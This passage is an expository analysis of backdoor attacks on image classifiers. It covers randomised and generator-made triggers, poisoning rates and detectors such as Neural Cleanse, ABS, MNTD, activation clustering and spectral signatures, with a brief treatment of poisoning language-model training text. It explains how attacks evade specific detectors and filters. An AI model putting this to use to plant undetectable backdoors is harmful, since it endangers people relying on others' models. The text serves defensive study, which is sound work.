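A network's design might let a trigger work in different positions without the attacker having to train it in each one. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each one responds at each place. Some designs then apply global average pooling, which replaces each filter's grid of responses with its average and so discards the positions. Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, tested whether this lets a trigger trained in one position work in others.

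In a large network for recognising spoken words, the trigger was a short, high-pitched tone. Pooling let the tone work at the beginning, middle or end of a recording, even though without pooling it worked only where it had been placed in training. But in a smaller network that had to distinguish 30 words, pooling prevented the backdoor from forming.

The image results were much weaker. Koffas and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.2%, with a patterned square in one place. The attack's success rate reached 90% only when the square was in the same place during testing. Pooling raised the rate to 33% in three of the other cases, and poisoning many more images did not notably improve it. They suggest that the earlier layers of a deep image network discard spatial information before pooling. An attacker who wants a movable trigger in an image classifier therefore has to place it in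 different positions in the training data.

### How much training data does the attacker have to poison?

In the clearest measurement, again using the conditional generator on MNIST, Salem and colleagues poisoned 10% to 50% of the data in steps of ten percentage points. The backdoor worked every time at 30%, and its success rate fell at lower percentages, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

That result came from training the generator and the classifier together. They also tried a generator already trained on another dataset, CIFAR-10, and used it only to produce poisoned MNIST images. The classifier then learned the backdoor with full success when about 10% of the training data was poisoned. Joint training probably requires more poisoned examples because the generator keeps changing its patches as it learns. Using a pre-trained generator also requires less access, since the attacker only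 adds images to the training set and the victim does the training. Random patches need no access to the training procedure either.

The table compares these rates with those for other triggers. Except for the 30%, the researchers chose the rates for their experiments, and lower ones might have worked.

| Trigger | Share of training examples altered | Who trains the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
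| One pattern in random positions (Qiao and colleagues) | 1% | Attacker | 98.7% on average |
| Conditional generator, trained jointly (Salem and colleagues) | 30% | Attacker | 100% |
| Generator trained beforehand (Salem and colleagues) | About 10% | Victim | 100% |
| Input-specific pattern (Nguyen and Tran) | 20%, half with correct labels | Attacker | 99.3% to 99.8% |
| Single fixed warp (Nguyen and Tran) | 30%, two-thirds with correct labels | Attacker | 98.8% to 99.9% |

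The hidden-text attack also used 10%, and it too leaves the training to the victim.

Koffas and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 30% unrealistic, and they are right about an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset. Even 10% would be a thousand times the share of images that an outsider could control through the lapsed web domains described earlier. But an attacker who trains the model and hands it over needs little more than computing time to poison 30% of the data, and the victim never sees that data. Randomised triggers are therefore mainly a danger to people who use models that others have trained.

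This conclusion could change for very large datasets. Simple backdoors in language models needed a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size. If the same is true of randomised triggers in images, percentages measured on small datasets overstate the share of a large dataset that an outsider would need to poison. None of these image experiments tested this by varying the size of the dataset.

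### A less secret trigger

Random patches have another drawback for the attacker, which is that other people can activate the backdoor without knowing a secret pattern. Any piece of static in a permitted position should work, including one that somebody else has generated. A suspicious buyer could stamp static on a few photographs in each of the 784 positions and check whether one label keeps coming up at some of them. The buyer would have to guess the size of the patch, and would need a clean model for comparison, since static can make that misclassify images too. Salem and colleagues don't report trying this test. It would probably work less well against a generator, whose patches can come from a much narrower set that only the attacker can produce.

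## Why do tools that reconstruct triggers miss randomised ones?

A buyer who stamps patches of static on photographs has to guess what the trigger looks like. Trigger inversion instead searches for the trigger, using the model to guide the search. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the best-known tool of this kind, and later papers usually compare their own tools with it.

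Salem and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their models with randomised triggers, and it classified all of them as clean. They said this might be because the triggers varied and because every label in the models had a backdoor. The second reason would apply equally to fixed triggers and could explain the result by itself.

### How Neural Cleanse works

To make an ordinary classifier call every picture a bird, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. In a model with a backdoor for "bird", a few white pixels are enough, and the same pixels work on every picture. Neural Cleanse measures how large a change each label requires and looks for a label that requires an unusually small one.

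The search takes one label y at a time and stamps a pattern Δ on clean images through a mask m:

x' = (1−m)·x + m·Δ

This is the stamping formula from earlier with one difference, which is that the mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.4 mixes 40% of the pattern's pixel with 60% of the original. Because the mask can change gradually, an algorithm can improve it in small steps, much as training improves a model's weights. Here the weights stay as they are, and the algorithm adjusts only m and Δ to make this sum as small as possible over the clean images:

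ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ·|m|

The first term is the loss, which is low when the model f gives the stamped images the label y. The second is a weight λ times the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. Raising λ favours smaller masks over patterns that work more reliably. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the final pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

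The tool repeats the search for every label, so a ten-label model yields ten masks. Searching a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, although dropping unpromising labels early cut that to 1.3 hours.

### Deciding which mask is too small

Suppose the ten masks have these sizes (the numbers are invented):

20, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105, 108, 112

The median is 98.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The tool calculates each mask's distance from the median, which is 78.5 for the first label and between 1.5 and 13.5 for the others. The median of those ten distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6.5. Statisticians use the MAD because a few extreme values barely affect it. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gives 9.6 here.

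A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD. The first label scores 78.5 / 9.6 = 8.1, far above the threshold of 2, so the tool reports a backdoor for that label. The label with a mask of 112 scores 1.4, and the tool would not flag it even with a higher score, because only unusually small masks are suspicious.

The threshold is not very strict. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the median, which would be 29 labels out of 1,283. In the large face-recognition model, Neural Cleanse found the real target label but also flagged 23 harmless ones.

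In the main tests, all six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. But the patterns the search found often differed from the attacker's triggers. For a digit classifier with a 16-pixel trigger, the search returned a mask of size 12 in the same place. For one face-recognition model, made by another team with a different method, the mask was about an eleventh of the trigger's size and in another part of the picture.

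### Does a changing trigger defeat the search?

Neural Cleanse's search needs only some small pattern that works on nearly every image, whether or not the attacker used it. This is a weaker requirement than the one Salem and colleagues describe, who say that the tool assumes a trigger with one pattern in one place.

A randomised trigger with a single target label gives a defender an enormous number of patterns to find, because any one of the attacker's patches behaves like a fixed trigger when kept in one permitted position. A 5 by 5 patch covers 2.4% of a 32 by 32 image, so its mask should be small compared with those of ordinary labels.

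Two of Wang and colleagues' tests support this reasoning, though neither used a trigger that changed from input to input. In the first, they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the same for every image, and the tool detected the backdoor in all four models they tried. In the second, they trained a traffic-sign model to respond to a white square in any of nine positions, all with the same target label. One search found only one of the nine positions. After three rounds of searching for a trigger and retraining the model to ignore it, the attack success rate was below 5% for every position.

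Removal took fewer than the nine rounds one would expect, so removing one position probably weakened others too. Whether the same would happen with 10⁶⁰ patches depends on what the model has learned. If it uses one simple rule to recognise static, retraining on a few examples might undo that rule, but retraining on a single patch might also leave most of the others working.

In practice, the search can still miss a reusable pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model to label any image with a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs, but in the other 40% it found a shape that probably represented a wing. Adding a wing also makes a classifier label an image as an aeroplane, but it changes many more pixels, so the aeroplane label no longer stands out from the others.

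Large triggers are also hard to detect, because their masks are close in size to those of ordinary labels. With one type of network, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of a CIFAR-10 image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. The limit varies widely with the task. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 18% of a handwritten digit image. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of a face image in the model with 1,283 labels, where it takes a larger change to make the model output an ordinary label.

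Detection also depends on how many clean images the tool has. For triggers covering 6% of the image, Liu and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per label. A buyer who downloads a model with a handful of sample pictures is closer to the second case.

Other kinds of trigger do remove what the search looks for. With Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, a pattern made for one image usually fails on another, so there may be no small pattern that works on every image. The table shows what Neural Cleanse should be able to find in each case if its search works perfectly.

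| Backdoor | Is there a small pattern that sends every image to one label? | Would that label stand out from the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, one target label | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised patch, one target label | Yes, very many | Yes |
| Separate patches for every label | Yes, for each label | No, all the masks are small |
| One fixed patch that moves each class to the next | No | No |
| Input-specific pattern | Probably not | Probably not |
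| Warp of the whole image | Probably not | Probably not |

Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that inversion tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input. A randomised patch varies a great deal but is still reusable, so it is one of the easier cases for these tools as long as there is only one target label.

### When every label has a backdoor

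Salem and colleagues ran their tests of Neural Cleanse on models in which every label was a possible target. Suppose that the ten masks of such a model have these sizes:

18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22

The median is 20 and the MAD is 1, which scales to 1.4826. The smallest masks are 2 away from the median, so they score 2 / 1.4826 = 1.35. No label scores near the threshold, so the tool reports a clean model, even though the search has found a tiny working trigger for each of the ten labels.

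A clean model can even score higher than this backdoored one. If we remove the backdoor from the first example by changing the 20 to 98, the smallest mask is 88 and scores about 1.5. Salem and colleagues were surprised that several of their backdoored models had a lower anomaly index than the clean model. The same would happen with fixed triggers, because the index measures only how much the labels differ from one another.

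Wang and colleagues had already stated that their method assumes most labels have no backdoor, and had measured where it stops working. They used a separate fixed trigger for each target label:

| Task | Labels in the model | Most backdoored labels that the tool could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 8 (19%) |
| Faces, smaller set | 65 | 24 (37%) |
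| Faces, larger set | 1,283 | 375 (29%) |

Beyond those numbers, the comparison between labels failed, but the search still found the right trigger for every backdoored label in the traffic-sign models. Each of those masks was smaller than any mask for a clean label. When all 43 labels had backdoors, retraining the model to ignore all the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

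A defender can therefore learn more from Neural Cleanse by looking at the masks as well as the anomaly index. Ten masks of about 20 pixels each would look suspicious to anyone who knew that masks for a clean model on the same task usually need about 100. That comparison requires a clean model, or at least experience with similar ones, which a buyer may not have. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a cautious defender inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye, which would be easier with a white square than with a patch of static.

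In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), Xu, Wang and colleagues ran something close to a control experiment, because they changed the target labels while keeping each model's trigger fixed. The trigger led to a single label in one set of models, while in the other it moved every class to the next one, so a 3 became a 4. They scored each tool by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

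On handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse scored 92.4% for backdoors with one target label but 51.5% for those that moved each class to another label, even though the trigger was fixed. In the second kind, no single pattern sends all images to one label. The cause is slightly different in Salem and colleagues' models, where every label has patterns that do. Both failures come from the choice of target labels, and neither requires the trigger to vary.

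For backdoors that affect only some classes, Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each pair of starting class and target label. A ten-label model then needs 90 searches instead of ten. This worked when they tested it on a digit classifier with one backdoored pair. A trigger that moved every class to the next would affect only ten of the 90 pairs, so those pairs might still stand out.

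Xu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 make Salem and colleagues' finding on that dataset even harder to interpret. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse scored only 53.7% against one fixed trigger with one target label, hardly better than chance. Their CIFAR-10 models were weak, with about 61% accuracy on clean images, and small changes to an image may be enough to produce any label in a weak classifier. Liu and colleagues got much better results with the tool on the same dataset but a different network. Wrong settings can also cause poor results, and they are common enough that the tool's developers warn users about them.

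Showing that randomness defeats Neural Cleanse would require testing four groups of models, covering fixed and randomised triggers, each with one target label and with all labels as targets. The two groups with one target label matter most, because the anomaly index could work in both and any difference between them would come from the trigger. Salem and colleagues built randomised backdoors with one target label, but they ran the model-scanning tools only on the versions that targeted every label.

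### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu and colleagues designed ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, to avoid some of Neural Cleanse's problems. It starts with the neurons inside the network instead of the image. A neuron is one of the internal numbers that a network computes, and its value for a given input is its activation. ABS feeds the model an ordinary image, replaces one neuron's activation with a series of other values, and records how each label's score changes.

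Most neurons affect the output only a little, or differently depending on the picture. A neuron that carries a backdoor can sharply raise the score of one label whatever the picture shows. Some normal neurons do this too, such as one that detects antlers and raises the score for "deer", so ABS then searches for a trigger that activates the suspicious neuron. If it finds one that reliably makes the model give that label to images of other classes, it reports a backdoor.

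Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models covering seven network designs and six datasets. It detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings using only one image per label. They also scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, though this does not prove that somebody planted it.

ABS can handle some triggers that do not have a fixed pattern of pixels. Liu and colleagues included photo filters, one of which turns a picture yellowish and raises its contrast. The change to each pixel depends on the picture, but inside the network all the filtered pictures may activate the same neuron. The method does make three assumptions, which its developers state openly:

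- Each target label has only one trigger.
- The trigger works on images of every class.
- Stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score.

Salem and colleagues tested ABS on CIFAR-10, the only one of their datasets that the published version of ABS supported, and it detected none of their backdoors. Their randomised triggers clearly break the first assumption, but this may not explain the failure. A model could use one neuron to detect any patch of static, and ABS could then find that neuron.

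The number of target labels is another possible explanation, although ABS checks each suspicious neuron separately and so, unlike the anomaly index, doesn't need most labels to be clean. With ten target labels, the model has to detect a patch and use its position or pattern to choose a label. That may take several neurons working together, which would break the third assumption. Liu and colleagues say that ABS could stimulate groups of neurons with little extra programming, but that the number of possible groups would make the search far larger. Testing ABS on a randomised trigger with one target label would help to separate these explanations.

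### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

MNTD, the tool that Xu and colleagues developed, doesn't reconstruct a trigger at all. It treats the suspect model as an input and classifies it as clean or backdoored. The full name is Meta Neural Trojan Detection, and the classifier that judges other models is a meta-classifier. It works as follows:

1. The defender trains many small example models for the same task, half clean and half backdoored. Each backdoored model gets its own trigger, with a randomly chosen pattern, size, position, degree of transparency and target label. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 models of each kind.
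2. The defender feeds ten inputs to each model and joins its answers into one long list. With ten labels, that makes 10 × 10 = 100 numbers per model.
3. The meta-classifier, a small neural network, learns to tell the two kinds of model apart from those lists. The same training process adjusts the ten inputs so that they bring out the differences as clearly as possible.
4. To check a suspect model, the defender sends it the ten inputs and gives its answers to the meta-classifier.

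The ten inputs don't have to resemble a trigger, or even a photograph, because they start as random noise. The defender needs the suspect model's label probabilities but not its weights, so the method can work on a model that is available only over the internet. For the digit task, preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking each model then took less than three thousandths of a second, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

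MNTD can work even when the defender's example models are inaccurate. In the main tests, the defender had only 2% as much data as the full training set, and the clean example models for CIFAR-10 reached just 39% accuracy, but the average AUC across image, speech, text and electricity-use data exceeded 97%. Neural Cleanse failed on the backdoors that moved every class to the next, while MNTD scored 99.95% for digits and 98.6% for CIFAR-10, even though its training examples included no backdoors of that kind. When the suspect model had a network design that was absent from the training examples, MNTD scored lower, between 81% and 90% on a task of telling cats from dogs.

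The random triggers in Xu and colleagues' examples differed between models, but each model used the same trigger for every input. Salem and colleagues tested triggers that change with each input. They trained 50 meta-classifiers and applied them to CIFAR-10 models with their three kinds of randomised trigger. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood that the model has a backdoor.

| Trigger | Mean score | Meta-classifiers that flagged the model |
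|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.08 | not given |
| Random patches | 3.05 | 98% |
| Generator | 0.54 | 74% |
| Conditional generator | 1.47 | 98% |

MNTD successfully detected the model with random patches. Salem and colleagues used the default threshold, which is the median score of the models in the training set, and 49 of the 50 meta-classifiers flagged the model. They list MNTD among the defences that their attack can bypass and emphasise that the mean score dropped by a factor of 22 or more, but a model escapes detection only if its score falls below the threshold. When they trained a model with the conditional generator specifically to avoid this kind of detector, only one of the 50 meta-classifiers flagged it.

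The lower scores suggest that varying the trigger makes a model look less unusual to the meta-classifier, so the threshold must be set more precisely. This is better evidence about randomness than the Neural Cleanse result, because MNTD does not compare a model's labels with one another and performed well on fixed triggers that affected every class. The evidence would be stronger if the fixed-trigger models had as many target labels as the randomised ones.

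The 98% is a share of meta-classifiers, not of backdoored models, so it doesn't measure how often MNTD would catch a new model with a randomised trigger. It would also mean little if the same meta-classifiers flagged most clean models, and Salem and colleagues don't give that rate alongside it.

Adding randomised triggers to the examples in step 1 might improve the method. Xu and colleagues designed their training set so that defenders could extend it when new kinds of trigger appeared. They also proposed a version of the detector against attackers who know it in detail. The defender gives the meta-classifier new random weights for each round of checks, keeps them secret and adjusts only the ten inputs. This version scored between 76% and 97% against models made to avoid detection, averaging 89%.

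### Searching for many patterns instead of one

Neural Cleanse returns a single pattern for each label, which may be a poor guide to a backdoor that responds to many patterns. Qiao and colleagues found that even a model trained on one trigger responds to a continuous range of patterns, and they built a method that tries to describe the whole range, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA).

A generator usually learns a set of patterns from examples. A defender has no examples of the trigger, but can test any candidate by stamping it on clean images and measuring how often the model gives the target label. MESA trains several small generators using only this test, each with a different minimum success rate for the patterns it produces, for example 50%, 70% and 90%.

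Each generator must also produce patterns that are as varied as possible, spread evenly over all those that meet its threshold. The "max-entropy" in the name refers to this requirement, since entropy is a measure of spread. Without it, a generator could return the same successful pattern every time, and the defender would again have only one pattern.

MESA then chooses one of the generators at random, with set probabilities, to produce each pattern. Suppose 100 patterns pass the lowest mark, 50 of those pass the middle one and ten pass the highest, and MESA uses the three generators equally often. Each of the best ten patterns can come from any of the three, so its probability is (1/100 + 1/50 + 1/10) / 3, or about 4.3%. The probability is 1% for each of the 40 patterns that pass only the two lower marks, and about 0.3% for each of the remaining 50. A graph of these probabilities rises in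 steps, hence the "staircase". More generators would give smaller steps and a closer match to the true range.

With such a model of the triggers, a defender can stamp a new pattern on every image during retraining and teach the network to ignore the whole range. The method seems well suited to randomised triggers because attackers plant them in a similar way, but Qiao and colleagues tested it only on models with a single pattern. For a model trained on static, the range would be far larger, and the generators would have to find examples that represent it well. Some of that may be easy, because almost any patch of static should pass the test. The defender would also have to find out where in the image the patches work.

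### Searching in the representation

Input-specific triggers need a different approach, because a search for one pattern or a range of reusable patterns may find nothing. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion tools fail on triggers such as a change in an image's style because they look for a fixed pattern in the pixels. Triggers that look quite different in the pixels may still have similar effects on the network's internal representation of the image.

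In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 models on poisoned data, using the labels as usual, and plotted the models' representations of the images. The poisoned images formed their own cluster, whether or not the attacker had changed their labels. When the labels had been changed, these images came from many classes, so the network had evidently learned to give the trigger more weight than the content. When they trained without labels, the poisoned images lay close to other images of their true class.

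Neither of the two standard attacks in that experiment used randomised triggers. A randomised trigger with one target label seems likely to produce a similar cluster, since the network has to map every patch to the same answer at some point before the output. Ten target labels would probably produce ten or more clusters.

FeatureRE, a tool by Wang, Mei and colleagues, searches for an alteration that leaves images looking much the same but gives them a common feature in the representation, one that leads to the target label. The alteration can differ from image to image, so the search no longer depends on a reusable patch. A later tool, UNICORN, generalises this by also searching for the mathematical space in which the trigger has a simple form, such as the pixels or the representation. BTI-DBF instead starts by identifying the parts of the representation that the model uses for ordinary classification,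 then trains a generator to alter images in ways that affect the remaining parts.

A search that may alter every image differently can also find changes that fool a clean model, since all classifiers have adversarial examples. Each tool therefore has to limit the size of the change or require the altered images to have something in common, and a trigger that doesn't meet that restriction could go undetected. If a tool decides by comparing labels, a test of it on randomised patches would also have to use a single target label.

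### Looking for overconfidence

MM-BD detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. For each label, it searches all possible inputs, including meaningless ones, for the one that gives the largest margin, which is that label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A backdoor tends to give the model exceptionally high confidence in its target label, so that label's largest margin may stand out. The search requires no clean images and no assumptions about what the trigger looks like or whether it changes.

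A randomised trigger with one target label should therefore be no harder for MM-BD to detect than a fixed one, provided that training on varied patches produces the same overconfidence. But MM-BD still judges each label by comparing it with the others. If every label has a backdoor and all ten margins are large, the margins might not include an outlier. Neural Cleanse has the same problem when all ten masks are small.

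## Can poisoned training data be found, or its influence limited?

Neural Cleanse and similar tools examine only the finished model. A developer who trains on other people's images can also search the data for poisoned examples, or train in a way that limits their effect. Randomised triggers threaten such a developer too, because an attacker could use Salem and colleagues' pre-trained generator to plant a backdoor by altering only the training images.

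### Sorting examples by their activations

A backdoored network can give the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. In one it recognises the features of a speed-limit sign, and in the other it recognises a stop sign plus the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argued that this difference should be visible in the network's activations. Their method works as follows:

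1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Feed every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the label scores.
3. Group the recorded activations by label, and treat each label separately from here on.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances between examples become less informative when there are thousands of numbers.
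5. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when all the data is clean. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use it to classify the examples left out. Let l be the number that receive the label they came with, and p the number that receive the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned. In the experiments, poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

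A faster test compares the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the class split about 15 to 85, while most clean classes split more evenly. But the most uneven clean classes split 30 to 70, as did a traffic-sign class with 30% poison, so size alone does not always distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones.

Chen and colleagues poisoned every class of the MNIST digits by labelling each triggered digit as the next one up. With 10% poison, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images as clean or poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, worse than calling every image clean. Activation clustering can therefore work when every label is a target, a case that defeats Neural Cleanse.

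The method also sorted every example correctly in a set of traffic signs and a set of film reviews. The trigger in the reviews was a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse", at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative.

### Giving each example an outlier score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a network on the suspect data and examine its representations one label at a time. Instead of forming clusters, they give each example a score:

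τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the representation of example i, and R̄ is the average representation of all examples with the same label. The vector v is the top singular vector of the representations after R̄ is subtracted from each, which is the direction in which they vary most. The dot product measures how far the example lies from the average in that direction, and squaring it makes distances on either side count equally.

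Suppose that ten images have the label "bird" and that each representation consists of two numbers (in practice there are many more). Eight are real birds, with four at (0, 1) and four at (0, −1), and two are poisoned images at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and subtracting it puts the birds at (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) and the poisoned images at (4, 0). The squares of the first coordinate now add up to 40 and those of the second to 8, so v points along the first coordinate. Each bird scores (−1)² = 1 and each poisoned image scores 4² = 16.

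The defender then assumes that at most ε examples per label are poisoned, removes the 1.5·ε highest-scoring examples from every label, and retrains from scratch. With ε = 2 in the example, the defender would remove both poisoned images and one bird.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. The triggers were single pixels and small X or L shapes. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was close to that of a clean network. In the worst of the main runs, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining reduced the success rate from 74.2% to 2%. A clean network gave the target label to 1.2% of the same images.

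Tran and colleagues chose the shape, position and colour of most of these triggers at random, but they did so once per attack rather than once per image, so each model had a fixed trigger.

They also proved a condition under which the score separates the two groups almost perfectly:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is now the poisoned share of the label's examples. For the condition to hold with a share of 10%, the averages must be at least √60σ (about 7.7σ) apart. With 1%, they must be at least about 24σ apart. The filter may still work when the condition fails, but smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

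*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the score to models that process program code, reports attacks that always succeeded with only 1% of the training data poisoned. The randomised triggers described earlier needed 10% or more in the experiments that measured the poisoning rate, which should make them easier to find.

### Do different patches look alike to the network?

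Both methods could work on randomised triggers because neither compares pixels. Patches that look different may still share a feature in the representation, because the network has to give them all the same label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) similarly attributes the success of spectral signatures to the trigger adding a consistent feature to all the poisoned examples.

Poisoned images labelled "truck" stand out from real trucks only if the network represents something that real trucks lack, such as the presence of static or the cat that is still in the picture. A feature that only raised the truck score would make the poisoned images resemble real trucks. The cat is there whatever the trigger looks like. Chen and colleagues suspect that this leftover content explains much of their method's success, because a network that can tell clean cats from clean trucks has to represent them differently.

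If the network represented randomised patches in many different ways, the poisoned examples would be widely scattered, σ² would rise, and the condition above would be harder to meet. If the network uses one rule to detect any patch of static, which seems plausible, the poisoned examples should stay close together.

Some evidence supports this optimistic view. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. Activation clustering still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly, without misclassifying the different kinds of digit as poison. The method can therefore handle varied images, although this test used a fixed trigger.

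Huang and colleagues got much worse results with other triggers. They applied both filters to CIFAR-10 data with a single target label, then trained new models on the remaining data. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Trigger | No filter | After spectral signatures | After activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 100% (94.9%) | 100% (93.0%) | 0% (85.9%) |
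| Faint picture over the whole image | 98.3% (94.1%) | 99.1% (92.8%) | 0% (77.2%) |
| Warp of the whole image | 98.6% (94.3%) | 98.1% (92.7%) | 99.0% (84.6%) |
| Small square, correct labels | 99.2% (94.8%) | 99.8% (92.9%) | 99.8% (76.0%) |

Spectral signatures failed on the small square because of the removal limit. The target label had 2,500 poisoned images, but the filter removed only 750 images from each label. The scores identified poisoned images well, since about 93% of the images removed from the target label were poisoned, but 1,801 poisoned images remained. Setting ε to the true number of poisoned images would have meant removing 3,750 images from every label, or three-quarters of the dataset.

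The defence failed more seriously against the warp, because none of the 750 images it removed from the target label was poisoned. The warp changes each picture's pixels differently, and the training data also contained correctly labelled images with other warps. Either of these could have prevented the network from forming a strong common feature.

The square with correct labels also counts against the optimistic view. Such images formed a separate cluster in Huang and colleagues' plots, described earlier, yet both filters missed nearly all of them. The researchers knew which images were poisoned when they coloured the plots, but a filter has to find the cluster without that knowledge, and the largest variation within a label may be unrelated to the trigger.

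Faint triggers can be hard to detect even when they are fixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned representations do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images, although Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in such cases.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude in their survey that these filters work on many mislabelled patch attacks, while many older data-cleaning tools perform poorly against input-specific triggers. Randomised patches are probably among the easier cases, since they are conspicuous, reusable and usually mislabelled. But this is an inference, because none of the filter experiments described here used a new patch for every image.

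### Would anyone notice 5,000 altered images?

If 10% of a dataset of 50,000 images is poisoned, 5,000 images have a visible patch, and most of those have the wrong label. A random sample of 50 images would contain about five altered ones on average, and the chance of it containing none is only about one in 200. A person checking the sample might take one square of static for a damaged file, but would find it hard to explain five similar squares that way, especially if one were on a frog labelled "truck".

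Even a count of the labels could expose an attack with a single target. Suppose the dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images, and the attacker alters 5,000 images at random and labels them all "truck". The truck label would then have about 9,500 images and every other label about 4,500. More than half of the "trucks" would be poisoned, which also breaks both filters' assumption that poisoned images are the minority. An attacker can keep the counts equal by spreading the poisoned images evenly over all ten labels. About 500 of the 5,000 images under each label would then be poisoned, close to the share in Tran and colleagues' more heavily poisoned tests.

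A short program could find nearly all patches of static by looking for large jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels, though it would also flag some gravel, leaves and printed text. It would be less useful against a generator that produces smoother patches.

Wrong labels are another clue, whatever the trigger. A developer can classify the images with a model trained on trusted data and inspect those where the model and the label disagree. Labelling mistakes are common in data collected from the web, so the list would be long, but clustering can shorten it. Chen and colleagues make a mosaic of small pictures from each suspicious cluster. In one mosaic, the images labelled as speed-limit signs were stop signs with yellow notes on them, which a person could recognise in seconds.

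These checks become much weaker when the attacker gives up the visible patch or the wrong label:

- Hidden text or a slight warp can make the trigger hard to see, but a mislabelled frog still looks like a frog.
- Correct labels defeat any check for mislabelling, but a visible patch can still give the attack away. In Huang and colleagues' version, the attacker also had to distort the images slightly so that the network would rely on the trigger.
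- A faint trigger on correctly labelled images may leave nothing that a person would notice.

Poisoned documents are also harder to find in larger training sets. Inspecting a random sample works when 10% of the data is poisoned, but the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If they made up the same share of the documents, a reader would need to check more than 400,000 documents for an even chance of finding a poisoned one.

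An automatic filter can check all the training data, but it has to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider one that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant 250,000, or about 287 million tokens. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is only 0.00029% of the text. They generously assume that the filter never removes harmless text.

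### Training without trusting the labels

A developer can also train on the whole dataset in a way that keeps a backdoor from forming. In ordinary training, the network learns to represent images and to label them at the same time, so a wrong label on a triggered image teaches it to detect the trigger. Huang and colleagues separate these two tasks in a three-stage method called decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD).

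The first stage does not use the labels. The developer makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, blurring or changing the colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations and to give different images different ones. Without labels, training does not reward the network for detecting a trigger, and the alterations often damage the trigger or crop it out. A frog image containing the trigger therefore gets a representation close to those of other frog images.

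In the second stage, the developer freezes that representation and trains only the final layers, this time with labels. If the triggered frog is labelled "truck", its position among the frogs makes that label hard to learn, and its loss stays high. The developer then keeps labels only for the half of the images with the lowest loss. For the four triggers in the table above, this trusted half contained between 6 and 38 of the 1,250 or 2,500 poisoned images that the attacker had planted.

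The third stage retrains the whole network on the trusted images with their labels and the other half without labels. The network predicts labels for the unlabelled half as it learns. This recovers most of the accuracy lost by freezing the representation.

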